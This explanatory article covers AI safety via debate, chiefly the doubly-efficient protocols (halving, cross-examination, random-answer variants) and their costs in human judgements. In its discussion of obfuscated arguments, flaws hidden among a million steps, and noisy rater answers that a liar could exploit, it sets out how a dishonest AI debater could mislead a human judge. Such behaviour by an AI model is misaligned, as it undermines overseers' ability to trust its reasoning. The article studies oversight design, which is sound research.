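# Debate with a constant number of human judgements: what a judge who asks few questions can verify

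## What does it mean to verify a computation with few human judgements?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that a person cannot check unaided. One AI model defends an answer, a second disputes it, and a judge with limited time or expertise decides who wins. Developers would then train the models on the verdicts. Some research on debate uses computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or communication a task requires. Researchers can use it to study exactly how many questions the judge must ask people before a verdict deserves trust.

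The number of human judgements matters because human judgement is slow and expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with the example of a language model that drafts a law or a legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a rater would have to be sure of every passage. If each sentence needs one judgement, a contract of 3,000 sentences needs 3,000 judgements to produce a single training label. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, adds the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He gained enormous power through a few key phrases whose effect the legislators did not see.

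Research reports raise the same difficulty, and AI agents already do lengthy research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an internal estimate that by October the company's agents completed, on their own, 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A reviewer could easily spend a working day retracing every step of such a task.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two agents receive a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents learn by self-play, much as Go programs do.

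Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All the considerations (beaches, temperatures, the month, every other destination) form a huge branching tree, and the judge sees one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both players pick their strongest replies and if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this last claim as an empirical one and left testing it to later work, apart from a small experiment in which the judge saw only a few pixels of an image.

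In their theoretical model, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters had unlimited computing power. Working alone, such a judge can solve the problems in the class P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. A judge who checks a solution that someone else has found can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further round of statement and reply lets the judge handle a larger class of problems. Irving and colleagues showed that when the number of rounds can grow polynomially, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Examples include playing a turn-limited game of Go perfectly and simulating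 a physical system over exponentially many steps, provided that a description of the system's state stays short.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can verify a large computation with few judgements. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below 2^100 and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half and gives counts in the same way. After 100 rounds the dispute has shrunk from more than 10^30 numbers to a single one. The judge only has to add and subtract until then, and finally tests whether that one number is prime.

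To play honestly, Alice has to know the exact number of primes in every range she splits, and the best known algorithm for counting them takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of digits. The theorem allows this because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models don't, and if honesty takes exponential effort while a plausible lie takes little, training could well reward lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this their main objection to the earlier framework in the abstract of their 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning paper.

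The 2018 result also doesn't count the questions put to people. Its judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which for a question of 100 symbols could mean 100 steps (n) or ten billion (n^5). To reduce the human time needed, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the judges' verdicts, so that people would decide only some of the debates. This might help a good deal in practice, but it gives no bound on how much human judgement a single debate needs. In slides on their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both gaps and add that the theory should allow for noise in human judgement and that the honest debater should beat even a liar with unlimited computing power.

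### Human judgement as an oracle

Counting the questions put to people requires separating them from the rest of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this with an oracle, an old device from complexity theory.

A computation is a sequence of T steps, each of which reads a few earlier results and writes one new one. In the formal version, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writes one bit (a 0 or a 1) at each step. In the intended application, a language model follows instructions in ordinary language. Most steps are mechanical, but some require human judgement. At those steps, the machine writes a question and receives a yes or a no from the human judgement oracle. The oracle is a black box, meaning that the theory includes no assumptions about how it reaches its answers. Each question to the oracle is called a judgement query. The query's length, written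 l, includes everything the person has to read to answer it, so a query about a chapter is much longer than a query about a sentence.

In the simplest version, the oracle gives the same answer to the same query every time. In a more realistic version, each answer is a random draw, as if a different rater replied each time. The oracle can also stand for other external feedback, such as search results or sensor readings.

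The transcript is the step-by-step record of the computation that Alice claims to have carried out. It has T entries, and the last is the output. An entry produced by a mechanical step depends on a small fixed number of other entries, and one produced by a judgement query depends on up to l. Anyone who has those entries can check the step without reading the rest. Verifying a computation with little work depends on this local structure, and the protocols that settle a long computation with one human judgement use it directly.

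The approach assumes that the work can be broken into steps that people can judge, which may not be true of all work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* responds with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Human judgement and the AI's work are both computations, so if the hypothesis holds, the AI's work has a version in human-judgeable steps that is only polynomially longer. The post concedes that this offers limited reassurance. If the slow-down is quadratic, a million steps for the AI become a trillion steps for people to judge, too many for any model to write out. Attempts to shorten the record introduce obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

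Theorists state these quantities in big-O notation, which leaves out constant factors. A quantity that is O(T) is at most some fixed multiple of T once T is large. One that is O(1) stays below a fixed bound however large T becomes. O(log T) lies between them and grows very slowly. For a computation of a million steps, the base-2 logarithm of T is about 20, so a debater who works in time O(T log T) takes about twenty times as long as the computation itself, ignoring constants. The constants can matter a great deal when the steps are human judgements. "A constant number of queries" could mean one query or ten thousand, so a developer learns little from the phrase until someone works out the number.

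### The definition of a debate protocol

A debate protocol specifies how an honest Alice and an honest Bob behave and how the verifier decides. All three receive the same input, of length n. The debaters exchange messages in rounds, and each message may depend on the input and on all earlier messages. The verifier is a procedure that reads the debate, may make judgement queries, and declares a winner by outputting 1 if it accepts Alice's claim and 0 if it rejects it.

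Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol by three quantities: the time that the honest debaters need, the time that the verifier needs, and the number q of judgement queries that the verifier makes. In their notation it is a (P_time, V_time, q) debate protocol. It has completeness c and soundness s, where c lies above one half and s below it, if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** when the claim is true, honest Alice gets the verifier to accept it with probability at least c, whatever strategy Bob follows.
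- **Soundness:** when the claim is false and Bob is honest, the verifier accepts it with probability at most s, whatever strategy Alice follows.

"Whatever strategy" includes strategies that take unlimited computing time. The limit P_time applies to the honest debaters alone. A dishonest Alice may spend a thousand years of computation on one misleading message, and honest Bob has to beat her within his ordinary budget. Without this condition, victory might go to whichever side had more computing power, and a verdict would be poor evidence about the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard the condition as a formal version of the 2018 hope that telling the truth should be easier than lying. (The liar's advantage is purely computational, however. The oracle's answers depend on the query and on nothing else in the debate, so a debater who wears down or charms the human judge falls outside the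 model.)

The definition excludes two useless protocols. In the first, the verifier ignores both debaters and carries out the whole computation itself. Its verdicts are right, but it may need as many as T judgement queries. In the second, the verifier always believes Alice, so it needs no queries but accepts every false claim.

Doubly-efficient debate refers to protocols that avoid both extremes. The honest debaters need only polynomial time, and the verifier's time grows at most linearly with the length of the input and the length of a query. The number of judgement queries grows more slowly than the input and ideally stays constant. In the ideal case, a rater checking the legal contract sees the same small number of sentences whether the contract runs to ten pages or a thousand.

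When the oracle is deterministic, the honest side can win every time, so c is 1 and s is 0. When its answers are random, there is some chance of a wrong verdict, and the usual remedy is to repeat the debate and take the majority result. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 0.6, the majority over 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time. This multiplies the number of judgement queries by 101, which is still a constant in theory but noticeably raises the cost of paying human raters.

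### Whose questions cost human time

Alice and Bob may also query the oracle, but their queries do not count towards q because in practice no person answers them. When Alice reaches a step that calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say, using her pretraining or what she has learned in earlier debates. Bob does the same when he looks for mistakes. Only the verifier asks a real human rater, so the number of human judgements in one debate is exactly the number of queries the verifier makes. This bound applies to each debate, so a training run of a million debates with one query each still uses a million human judgements, unless a learned predictor replaces some of the raters.

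This accounting relies on the debaters predicting human judgements well. If Bob misjudges what people would say, he may challenge a sound step and lose, or let a flawed one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can simulate human judgement very accurately on any query, and acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. They leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

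Human raters answer the verifier's queries only during training, while the two models play the debate game against each other. Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate but without human feedback, and Alice's answer would stand unless Bob pointed out a flaw. In the 2018 proposal, the agents could stop after stating their answers, without debating. The formal guarantee does not automatically carry over to deployed models, because no verifier with access to people is there to settle a dispute. Users have to trust that Bob learned in training to point out flaws.

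### A literature review in the model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate all this with a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A researcher writes a plan in plain language:

1. Search the literature for studies on the subject.
2. Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks of intervention.
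3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ from study to study.
4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

The plan corresponds to the machine, the existing literature is its input, and Alice's record of how she carried out each instruction is the transcript. Much of the work is mechanical, such as reading the length of a trial from the paper or calculating the statistics. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires judgement. Each such decision is one judgement query, and its length is the length of the text a rater needs to see.

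In a harder version, the researcher supplies only the question, and Alice has to produce a plan and a step-by-step justification of it before she carries it out. Complexity theorists call the plan and its justification together a witness, a proposed solution that someone else can check. Checking it takes more judgement queries, because people have to agree that each step of the justification is clearly correct.

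Suppose the search in the simpler version finds 400 studies. Raters who checked Alice's work in full would have to answer the question about flaws 400 times to produce one label. In a debate, Alice still answers the question for all 400 studies and gives the passages that support each answer, and Bob still goes through the whole list, but both are only predicting what raters would say. If Bob disputes her answer on a single study, the raters only have to look at that study, and the same would be true if the search had found 4,000.

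## How can a single human judgement settle a long computation?

If a transcript leads to a false conclusion, at least one of its steps is wrong, and checking a single step takes at most one human judgement. The hard part is finding a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that search to Bob and give two protocols for it. In the halving protocol, Alice and Bob narrow the dispute round by round to a single step. In the cross-examination protocol, Alice writes out the whole transcript and Bob points to a mistake. Both protocols assume that the human judgement oracle always gives the same answer to the same query, and debate takes more work when raters disagree or err.

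### Halving the dispute

The halving protocol resembles the prime-counting game, except that the debaters split a stretch of time instead of a range of numbers. It works with configurations, which are complete snapshots of the machine between two steps: the contents of its memory, the place where it will next read or write, and the instruction it has reached. Anyone with the snapshot can continue the computation without knowing what came before. For a language model working through a plan, the snapshot would be its notes so far and its place in the plan. A configuration is S bits long, where S is the amount of memory the computation uses.

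Alice claims that the machine accepts the input after T steps. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice states the configuration that she says the machine reached halfway.
2. Bob names the half he disputes, either from the start to the middle or from the middle to the end.
3. The disputed half becomes the new claim, and Alice states the configuration at its midpoint.
4. After about log T rounds, the disputed stretch is one step long. The verifier checks that all of Alice's configurations are well formed and that the last step follows the machine's rules. If that step calls for human judgement, the verifier puts the query to a person.

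(The printed specification sends the debaters into the half that Bob did not dispute. This is evidently a slip, since the proof depends on following his choice.)

Suppose a charity wants to count how many of eight grant applications are eligible, and eligibility is a matter of human judgement. People would accept the first, third, fourth and seventh, so the correct total is four. Alice claims five. She says the count was three after four applications, which is correct, so Bob disputes her count for the last four. She then says it was four after six applications. Bob's own count is three, so he disputes her count for the fifth and sixth. Alice says the count was still three after the fifth, so they disagree only about the sixth. The verifier asks a rater to judge only the sixth application. The rater says it is ineligible, so Alice loses.

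Alice could have put the false number somewhere else, but she could not have avoided giving one. If both halves of a claim are correct, the whole claim is correct, so a false claim has at least one false half. Bob finds a false half by running the machine from the start of the disputed stretch to the midpoint and comparing the result with Alice's configuration. If they differ, the earlier half is false; otherwise, the later half is false. The disputed claim therefore stays false in every round, and Alice finally has to defend a false claim about one step, which the verifier catches.

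When Alice is right, she runs the machine once and states the true configurations. Both halves are then true in every round, so a dishonest Bob can only choose which true step the verifier checks. The honest side wins every time, so the completeness is 1 and the soundness is 0.

Alice runs the computation once. Bob reruns half of it, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, which adds up to at most a fixed multiple of T steps. Simulating a step takes up to log T time, because writing down the machine's position in its memory can take that many bits. Each honest debater therefore needs time O(T log T). The verifier reads about log T configurations of S bits each, which takes time O(S log T). Doubling the length of the computation adds one round to the debate but no human judgements.

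Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this result in Theorem 5.1, which gives the number of judgement queries as O(1). The proof gives a more useful bound of at most one query, because the verifier simulates exactly one step. If that step is mechanical, the verifier makes no queries.

### Pointing at one step

Halving works poorly for computations that use a lot of memory. A model that drafts a contract has to keep the whole draft in its notes, so every configuration is at least as long as the contract, and the verifier has to read a configuration in every round.

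In the cross-examination protocol, Alice writes out the full transcript, which has T entries. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong and lists the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only these entries, never a configuration, and checks whether the disputed one follows from the others, using one judgement query if necessary. Alice wins if it does and loses otherwise.

Bob has to choose his entry carefully, because a false entry can still follow correctly from the entries before it. In the charity example, the true running count is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, and Alice writes 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5. Her last three numbers are false, but only the sixth doesn't follow from the entry before it. The seventh application is eligible, so adding one to her four correctly gives five. If Bob points at the final total, the verifier sees the count stay at five for an ineligible application,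 finds nothing wrong, and declares Alice the winner.

An honest Bob runs the computation himself and points at the first entry where Alice's transcript differs from his own. All the earlier entries are correct, so the false entry cannot follow from them. This proves soundness, provided that the transcript ends in the answer Alice claims. Otherwise she could write a correct transcript that ends in "no" while claiming "yes". The verifier can rule this out by reading one more entry, the last.

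To check completeness, suppose that Alice's transcript is correct and Bob falsely claims that one of its million steps is wrong. The verifier redoes that step, gets the same result as Alice, and rules against Bob. Bob gets only one objection, so he can't wear the judge down with a long list of doubtful ones. A false objection still requires one human judgement if the disputed step needs one.

Bob could cheat more subtly by listing the wrong earlier entries, so that a correct step appears not to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not explain how the verifier guards against this. Guarding against it is easy when the plan determines in advance which entries each step uses, as in the charity example, where step six always uses the fifth count and the sixth application. For other computations, complexity theorists have a standard way to rearrange the work so that the entries each step uses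 no longer depend on the data. This lengthens the computation by a factor of about log T.

The verdict depends on the transcript as well as the answer. If Alice reaches the right total through two errors that cancel out, Bob can point to either error and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe their protocols as a form of process-based feedback, in which developers supervise a model's reasoning and not just its final output.

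### What the two protocols cost

Theorem 5.3 covers the cross-examination protocol. Each honest debater again needs O(T log T) time, since each runs the computation once. The verifier reads at most about l entries, where l is the length of a query, and needs about log T bits to specify each entry's position in the transcript. It therefore takes O(l log T) time, regardless of the amount of memory.

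To compare the two, suppose a computation takes T = 2^20 steps (about a million, so log T is 20), with S = 10,000 bits of memory and queries of l = 500 bits. The figures below are calculated from the bounds and ignore constant factors, so the ratio between them matters more than their exact values.

| | Halving | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each honest debater | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
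| Verifier time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Judgement queries | O(1); at most one in the proof | O(1); at most one in the proof |
| Completeness and soundness | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Bits the verifier reads in the example | about 200,000 | about 10,000 |
| Human questions in the example | at most one | at most one |

Alice's transcript in this example is about a million bits long, so the verifier reads roughly a fifth of it under halving and a hundredth under cross-examination. Software can do nearly all of this reading. The rater sees only the 500-bit query, which is about 60 characters of ordinary text, or one short sentence.

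With ten million bits of memory, the halving figure would rise to 200 million bits, far more than the transcript, while the cross-examination figure would stay at 10,000. The cross-examination figure can exceed the halving figure by at most a constant factor, because the machine has to hold a query in memory before making it, so l is never larger than S.

Both protocols save only human time. Alice and Bob each go through the entire computation, so together they do at least twice as much work as a single model would.

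### Why Alice has to commit first

The cross-examination protocol fails if Alice can change her transcript after Bob has picked a step to dispute. Suppose she learns that Bob disputes the sixth step before the verifier asks her for the entries it needs. She can then say that the count was already four after five applications and stayed at four after the sixth, which makes that step correct and moves the error to an earlier one. If Bob had disputed the fifth step instead, she would have said that the count was three both before and after it. Each answer looks correct on its own, even though no single transcript contains them all.

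A team at OpenAI met this problem in 2019 in debates between people. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a physics question about an iceberg floating in a tub with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together do not. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent disputed the displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent disputed the overflow. The honest debater could try to point out this switch in the few words allowed, but that did not seem to work reliably.

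Their remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has to say what "the iceberg" means without knowing which part of the argument is under attack. If it gives a definite answer, the honest debater attacks whichever claim that answer makes false. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues could not copy people, so they devised substitutes. In one, which they had not tested, each side has two members, and one waits outside the room to answer later without having heard the rest of the debate.

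Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate with cross-examination as one in which the debaters and the verifier can all question separate copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. This is easy to arrange with language models, because a developer can run the same model several times or delete the earlier messages from its context before asking the question. A copy of Alice then receives only the input and a request for, say, the fifth entry. Its context doesn't show whether Bob disputed step five, step six or nothing, so it can't adjust its answer to his objection.

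For a transcript of a million entries, a developer could get the same result by saving Alice's text before Bob sees it. Copies are needed when the full record is too long to write down. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation with exponentially many steps, whose configurations are also too long for the judge to read. Alice can therefore describe each configuration only vaguely, and after a couple of rounds of halving Bob can no longer tell which half of her account contains the error. With copies, he can ask for any bit of any configuration, as though Alice had written them all down at the start. In the model with unlimited debaters, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to write down and check.

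A model's output is also partly random, so two copies may disagree by chance. Barnes and colleagues suggest treating the answer that copies give more than half the time as the commitment, and repeating the question to expose any departure from it. They also worry that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, even though the opponent is the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move. They suspect that such a game has no stable solution, which could make training erratic.

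This worry applies less to the protocol in Theorem 5.3, because the honest side has a strategy that wins against every opponent and does not depend on surprise. However, the proof shows only that this strategy exists, and training might not find it.

### When Alice also proposes the solution

In Theorem 7.1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the cross-examination protocol to the harder case in which Alice must also find the solution. She first states a witness, which consists of her solution and the argument for it. The machine is now a procedure for checking witnesses. Alice writes the transcript of that check, Bob points to a step, and the verifier proceeds as before.

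In the earlier example, Alice submits a draft contract of 3,000 sentences with a written justification. The checking procedure calls for a judgement on whether the justification shows each sentence to be harmless. It could also call for a judgement on whether each pair of sentences conflicts. There are about 4.5 million pairs, and at a minute each, a rater working full time would need more than 35 years to judge them. In the debate, Alice predicts the answer for every pair, Bob looks for one she got wrong, and the rater judges at most one pair.

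The proof takes only a few lines. If Alice has a sound witness, the check succeeds and every step of its transcript is correct, so Bob has nothing to point at. If no sound witness exists, the check fails for whatever Alice submits, and a transcript in which it succeeds must contain a wrong step. The verifier's time and the number of judgement queries are the same as before. (The theorem gives the debaters' time as O(T), but the proof simply carries over the costs of Theorem 5.3, so the figure should be O(T log T).)

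Bob only has to check Alice's solution, not find his own. If he wins, he has shown that her witness fails, but a better one may still exist. Alice's time limit starts once she has the witness. Finding it may be far harder than checking it, and the theorem doesn't help with that search.

If Alice wins, people who reflected on every step of her argument would accept it, but the contract may still be unsafe. If careful readers would approve a harmful clause even after considering every sentence and every pair, Alice can defend that clause and win.

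### Older games with competing provers

The halving argument goes back to work on computation in the 1970s and early 1980s. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), in *Alternation*, studied hypothetical machines with two kinds of branch. At an existential branch, the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch it accepts only if all of them do. To test whether an ordinary machine gets from one configuration to another, the alternating machine guesses a middle configuration with an existential branch and checks both halves with a universal one. In the halving protocol, Alice supplies the guess and Bob picks the half to check. Chandra and colleagues noted that Walter Savitch had used a similar technique. Their paper also proves that alternating machines running in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and what is known about debates with unlimited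 debaters is based on this theorem. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, restate it in terms of two-person games in which both players see every move.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) open *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* with the example of a busy voter who can't follow a whole debate. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the voter can usually identify the winner by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. They limited how much of the debate the voter reads, but did not consider questions that only an outside judge can answer.

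In *Making games short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied games between competing provers with unlimited computing power, where neither prover sees everything the other tells the verifier. When the provers can take polynomially many turns, these games solve exactly the problems in EXP, those solvable in exponential time. When each prover takes a single turn, simultaneously, they solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, according to the summary in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. Feige and Kilian's proofs rewrite the computation in algebraic form. Human judgement is a black box that nobody can rewrite this way, so the results do not carry over to it.

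The closest practical relative of AI debate comes from cloud computing. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) considered a client with a weak computer who sends the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest. Their protocol for general computations takes a logarithmic number of rounds and uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of long strings. It is secure only if cheats cannot find two strings with the same hash, so a server with unlimited computing power could break it. The halving protocol doesn't have this weakness, but its verifier has to read whole configurations. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs, tested it on live cloud servers and judged it practical. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that a protocol from this line of research is now used commercially to give competing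 parties an incentive to be truthful. Blockchain research uses similar searches for the first point of disagreement, for example in *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022).

A client who delegates a computation can run the last disputed step on their own computer. In AI debate that step may be a question of judgement, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed proofs that still worked when nobody could look inside the procedure that answers it. They did this by using only the simplest parts of the older theory: running the computation, comparing results and checking one step.

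### What the transcript has to be like

A single human judgement can settle a long computation only if there is a transcript that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and a limitation of their results. The charity example meets this requirement, because eight people could read the eight applications and add up the answers. The debate reaches the verdict they would have reached, without anyone having to do that work.

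For some work there may be no such transcript. Suppose a model predicts that a molecule will be toxic because of weak patterns across millions of measurements. The prediction may be accurate, but if it can't be reached through steps that a chemist could judge, Alice has nothing to write down. She would need a different argument for the same conclusion, and one of reasonable length may not exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may carry out feasible computations of this kind. They leave open whether another form of debate could cover them while keeping the amount of computation an honest debater needs small.

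Bob also has to be able to recheck the whole transcript, because spot checks can miss an error. If Alice hides one wrong step among a million and Bob checks 10,000 at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it. If he misses it, he still has to pick a step, and that step will be correct, so Alice wins with a false claim. The theorems rule this out by assuming that Bob can accurately predict human judgement and has enough time to repeat everything Alice did. The guarantee does not extend to obfuscated arguments, because Bob doesn't have enough time to locate their flaws.

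A verdict that depends on one human answer is only as reliable as that answer, and the debater who chooses the question has an interest in the result. If raters answered one query in 10,000 wrongly, a transcript with a million judgement queries would contain about a hundred correct steps that would appear wrong, and a dishonest Bob would need to find only one of them.

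## How many judgements are needed when people disagree or err?

The one-query protocols assume that each query has a fixed answer, which is unrealistic because raters disagree with each other and one rater may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second set of theorems for a random version of the human judgement oracle, in which each query has its own fixed probability of a yes.

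The simple cross-examination protocol fails with such an oracle. Suppose three quarters of raters think that a study is clearly flawed. Alice honestly writes "flawed", Bob disputes it, and the verifier asks one rater. Alice loses a quarter of the time without having made a mistake, and Bob can worsen her odds by picking the question on which raters are most evenly split. The protocol also helps a dishonest Alice. On every question where raters disagree, she can write whichever answer suits her, and Bob cannot point to an answer that no rater would have given.

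Alice could instead state a probability rather than an answer, and the verifier could poll many raters about one disputed step and compare the result with her figure. This catches large lies but can miss small ones that add up. Suppose a proposal passes only if the answer to each of 1,000 questions is yes. If raters say yes to each question with probability 99.8%, the proposal passes about 13.5% of the time. If Alice puts each probability at 99.99%, it seems to pass about 90% of the time, although every figure she gives is within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. In general, misstatements of around 1/T at each of T steps can change the result greatly.

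Polling doesn't help much against lies this small. The verifier needs something like a thousand answers to one question to tell a true figure of 99.8% from one of 99.99%, since that many answers would contain about two noes in the first case and probably none in the second. With the same effort, it could have asked people each of the 1,000 questions once and done without the debaters.

### The Lipschitz constant

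Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to computations that small misstatements cannot upset. They measure this with a Lipschitz constant K, a term from calculus for a limit on how fast a function can change. Let M be the machine, O the real oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, on every input,

|P(M accepts with O) − P(M accepts with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one query).

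If K is 5 and no probability changes by more than one percentage point, the machine's chance of accepting changes by less than five percentage points. Three simple computations show how widely K can vary.

Suppose the machine picks one of N questions at random and outputs the answer. Its chance of accepting is the average of the N probabilities of a yes answer. If each probability changes by at most δ, the average also changes by at most δ, so K is about 1.

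In a **large majority vote**, the machine asks all N questions and accepts if most of the answers are yes. Suppose the expected share of yes answers is 1/2 + γ, where γ is the margin. With many questions, the actual share falls close to the expected one, so shifts well below γ hardly affect the outcome. A shift slightly above γ can turn near-certain acceptance into near-certain rejection, which changes the probability of acceptance by almost 1, so K is about 1/γ. If 60% of the answers are expected to be yes, γ is 0.1 and K is about 10.

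With a **unanimous verdict**, the machine accepts only if all N answers are yes. If each yes is certain and every probability then drops by a small δ, the chance of acceptance falls from 1 to (1 − δ)^N, which is about 1 − Nδ, so K is about N. A verdict that depends on whether the number of yes answers is even or odd is just as sensitive, because changing any one answer reverses it.

Any machine that runs for T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K of order T, so the theorem always formally applies, but it is useful only when K is much smaller than T.

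One can defend the restriction as common sense. If tiny changes in what raters say would overturn a conclusion, even polling every rater in the world would not make it very trustworthy. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) take this view in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, and distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements but depends on individual pieces of evidence. They assume an oracle with fixed answers, however, and measure fragility by fractional block sensitivity instead. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe, likewise assumes that small variations in the input probabilities do not affect the computation.

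However, many important tasks have the unanimous form. A contract is safe only if no clause is harmful, and a proof is valid only if every step is valid. The deterministic theorems cover these tasks, but the tasks have the largest K when answers are random. Moving to this more realistic oracle therefore excludes some of the tasks for which people most want debate.

### The protocol for random answers

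In Theorem 6.2, Alice claims that the machine accepts with probability at least 2/3, and Bob claims that it accepts with probability below 1/3. The debaters build the transcript together, one entry at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is 1, given the earlier entries it depends on. For a judgement query, this is the share of raters she expects to say yes. For a mechanical step it is 0 or 1.
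2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1, and neither sees the other's choice. The two numbers are added, and only the part after the decimal point counts.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it. He should stop it if Alice's probability is wrong.
5. If Bob stops the debate, the verifier polls r raters on that one step. Alice loses if the share of yes answers differs from her figure by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise she wins.
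6. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it.

Here d is 150K rounded up to a whole number, and r is 192d² ln 100. A more fragile computation has a larger d, which makes the tolerance narrower and the poll longer.

The joint draw stops either side from choosing convenient answers. Suppose Alice's probability is 0.75, her copy picks 0.62 and Bob's copy picks 0.81. The sum is 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the entry is 1. To force a 0, Bob would have had to know Alice's number before choosing his own. As long as one of the two numbers is random and hidden from the other side, the result is random too. In practice a developer could use a random number generator instead.

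In the caffeine review, suppose Alice excludes a study and says that three quarters of raters would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob stops the debate there, the verifier asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. With K = 1 the tolerance is 1/600, so the share must fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. Bob can stop the debate only once, just as he can object only once in the deterministic protocol. The verifier therefore never has to consider more than one step, but may have to ask raters about it many times.

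### Why the honest side has the better odds

Suppose first that the claim is true and Alice is honest. For each step, she predicts 192d² ln(100T) individual answers and states their average. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its expected value, shows that her average is off from the true probability by 1/(8d) or more with probability at most 1/(50T). The probability that this happens in at least one of the T steps is at most 2%.

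If she avoids a miss, her figures describe an oracle that differs from the real one by less than 1/d on every query. By the Lipschitz condition, running the machine with her figures instead of real raters lowers its acceptance probability by at most K/d, which is at most 1/150. The machine therefore accepts with probability at least 2/3 − 1/150 = 0.66.

Bob can only interfere by stopping the debate, presumably when the draws favour Alice. The poll then confirms her figure with probability at least 49/50, so he gains little. Allowing 2% for Alice's misses and 2% for unlucky polls gives 0.66 × 0.98 × 0.98, about 0.634. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the completeness as 3/5.

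Now suppose the claim is false and Bob is honest. He makes his own estimate of each probability and stops the debate if Alice's figure differs from his by at least 1/(2d). If her figure is wrong by 3/(4d) or more, he almost certainly stops her, and she loses the poll at least 49 times in 50. If it is wrong by less than 3/(8d), he almost certainly lets her continue. Between these limits he may do either, and both are safe because she will probably lose the poll if he stops her, and her figure is within 1/d of the truth if he doesn't.

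A dishonest Alice can choose her misstatements based on the draws so far, exaggerating only when it helps her. The proof works backwards from the last step, showing at each point that her remaining options are no better than running the machine with some oracle within 1/d of the real one. Her chance of winning is then at most 1/3 + 1/150, plus 0.06 for the ways the estimates and polls can mislead, which adds up to the theorem's soundness of 2/5.

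The honest side cannot win every time, because the computation is random. A machine that accepts true claims only two thirds of the time will sometimes give the wrong answer even when every entry is drawn correctly.

### What "constant" amounts to

In Theorem 6.2, the verifier makes O(K²) judgement queries and runs in time O(K² + l log T), where l is again the length of a query. The honest debaters need time O(K²T log T). If K stays fixed as the computation grows, the number of judgement queries stays fixed too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves work over running the computation directly only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, since otherwise K² grows at least as fast as T.

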